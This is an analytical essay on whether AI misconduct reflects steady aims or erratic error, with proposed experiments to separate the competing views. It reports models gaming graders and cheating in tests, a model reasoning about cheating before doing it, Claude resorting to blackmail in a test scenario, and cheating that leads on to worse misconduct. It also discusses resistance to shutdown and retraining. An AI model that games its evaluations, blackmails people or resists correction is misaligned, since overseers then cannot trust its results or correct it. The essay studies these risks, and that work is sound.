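A model that cheats in 10% of runs might have a steady aim, such as getting a high score, and cheat whenever this helps. Or it might make erratic mistakes that serve no purpose. These two cases pose different dangers even though the rate of cheating is the same. A system with a steady wrong aim will work around obstacles, and will probably get better at this as its abilities grow. An erratic system, like an unreliable machine, can cause a terrible accident but won't try to stop anyone from repairing it.

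Repeating each task helps to distinguish consistent cheating from random cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs, and a researcher runs every task five times. If the model always cheats on the same tenth of the tasks, it will cheat all five times on one task in ten. If it cheats at random, it will cheat all five times on only one task in 100,000, because 0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.00001. Gray Swan already runs each variant of its scenarios five times, so its records could help show which pattern occurs. But a model can also repeat a mistake without having an aim, so researchers would need to change the reward and see whether the cheating changed with it.

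Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misconduct of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like an attempt to do well in training and tests. The essay calls this fitness-seeking. The name recalls genetic fitness, which people mostly do not pursue. A fitness-seeking AI would differ from people because its aims would far too closely match what training selected for.

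The o3 experiment supports this description, since the grader gap grew with training and was absent for other authorities. Some of AISI's cases also support it, because the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Ajayi and colleagues found unreliable rankings, which is evidence against a fully consistent agent. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, GPT-4o and another model gave inconsistent answers to more than half of a set of questions about emoji when asked five times, but were highly consistent on mathematics. A model may be more consistent on subjects where training rewarded it than on those that training hardly covered.

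InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. This resembles emergent misalignment, except that the models learned to cheat from rewards rather than from examples of bad behaviour.

### How human these systems are

In 2012 Bostrom could treat human minds as a tight cluster and assume that an artificial mind might lie anywhere outside it. Language models are pretrained to predict enormous amounts of mostly human text, which gives them a connection with people that Bostrom's sand-counting machine did not have.

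In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that present methods will give a superintelligence strange motives, and that it will therefore create a world without value for humans. He spoke only for himself. Like Pope, he pointed out that a model already has concepts such as goodness when developers start to shape its motives. Models can also keep track of detailed human characters, and researchers find some features inside the models that people can recognise.

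Carlsmith still finds it plausible that models will have alien motives, because they are built very differently from people and some of their behaviour is bizarre. He quotes a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat, in which it kept repeating meaningless phrases such as "they parted illusions". But he thinks people should learn from successes as well as failures, so anyone who became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in 2023 should become somewhat less worried when later assistants do not.

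Pretraining explains some bad behaviour as well as some good. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude resorted to blackmail mainly because its safety training had not covered such situations, so it fell back on what it had learned from pretraining. In their view, it treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in a story might. Two findings support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training a model on documents about Claude's principles and on fiction in which AIs behaved admirably cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

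These results count against Heylighen's assumption that a model trained on human text will mostly absorb conventional ethics. They also change what human misconduct can show about machines, because conquest and blackmail are evidence about what is in the training data as well as about what another intelligent species happened to want.

Training after pretraining may move models away from human values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* compared the answers of 106 models with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Most of the models were further from the nearest national population than any two national populations were from each other. Of 21 models the researchers examined more closely, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country. The researchers attribute this to training that makes models into stable, controllable tools, whereas Mazeika and colleagues attribute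 the similarity between models to pretraining. Testing the same models before and after this later training would help settle which explanation is right.

Values outside the human range are not necessarily bad. The models in the survey comparison tended towards idealised, positive values, and a population of unusually considerate people would also be an outlier. But the comparison again relies on survey answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards results could change how a model behaves without changing those answers.

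A powerful machine would not be safe just because it resembled humans. Carlsmith would not trust a human with unlimited power over the universe either, and he notes that people generally don't let others shut them down or alter their values. A machine that did the same would be harder to correct. He would prefer an AI that follows instructions safely and does not resist retraining, though it may refuse to do something immoral.

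He also denies that strange motives must lead to disaster. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, can mistake a carefully altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, an error no human would make. But a system that is strange in some situations may not be strange in the ones that matter, and even if it is, it may not seek power. This is a good reply to anyone who infers catastrophe from alien motives alone, though it is less reassuring about a system that meets many new situations with nobody checking its work.

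### Experiments that would separate the views

Most of the existing evidence comes from comparing finished products, which differ in too many ways. Better experiments would change one thing and keep the rest the same.

| View | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence does not guarantee good values | Train copies of a very capable model towards different aims, then retest their abilities | Copies with harmful aims are just as capable |
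| Foolish aims are failures of reason | Give models a pointless aim, then let them reflect on it without further training | More capable models give up the aim more often |
| Intelligence tends to improve aims | Pretrain models of several sizes on the same text and give them identical later training | Larger models behave better, even on tasks with no honest solution |
| Human drives say little about machines | Remove stories about ambitious people and rebellious AIs from the pretraining text | Models seek power only where it helps with their task |
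| Training shapes goals in unintended ways | Change what the grader rewards and leave everything else alone | Models pursue the grader's approval in situations unlike those in training |

The third experiment would be the best test of Aaronson's view, because it removes the differences between developers that make Gray Swan's figures hard to interpret. It would also be expensive, since someone would have to pretrain several large models for it. The same later training might also affect the models differently, because a larger model may learn more from the same examples.

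The second experiment is cheaper, but its results are easier to misread. A model that gave up counting grains of sand might have reasoned its way to a better aim, as Müller and Cannon would expect, or it might have returned to the ordinary human concerns it learned in pretraining. Researchers could test which by starting with models whose pretraining text contained little moral discussion. If these models still gave up the pointless aim, and the more capable ones did so more readily, Häggström would have difficulty explaining the result. If they kept counting, a defender of reason could answer that they were still far from capable enough to develop good values.
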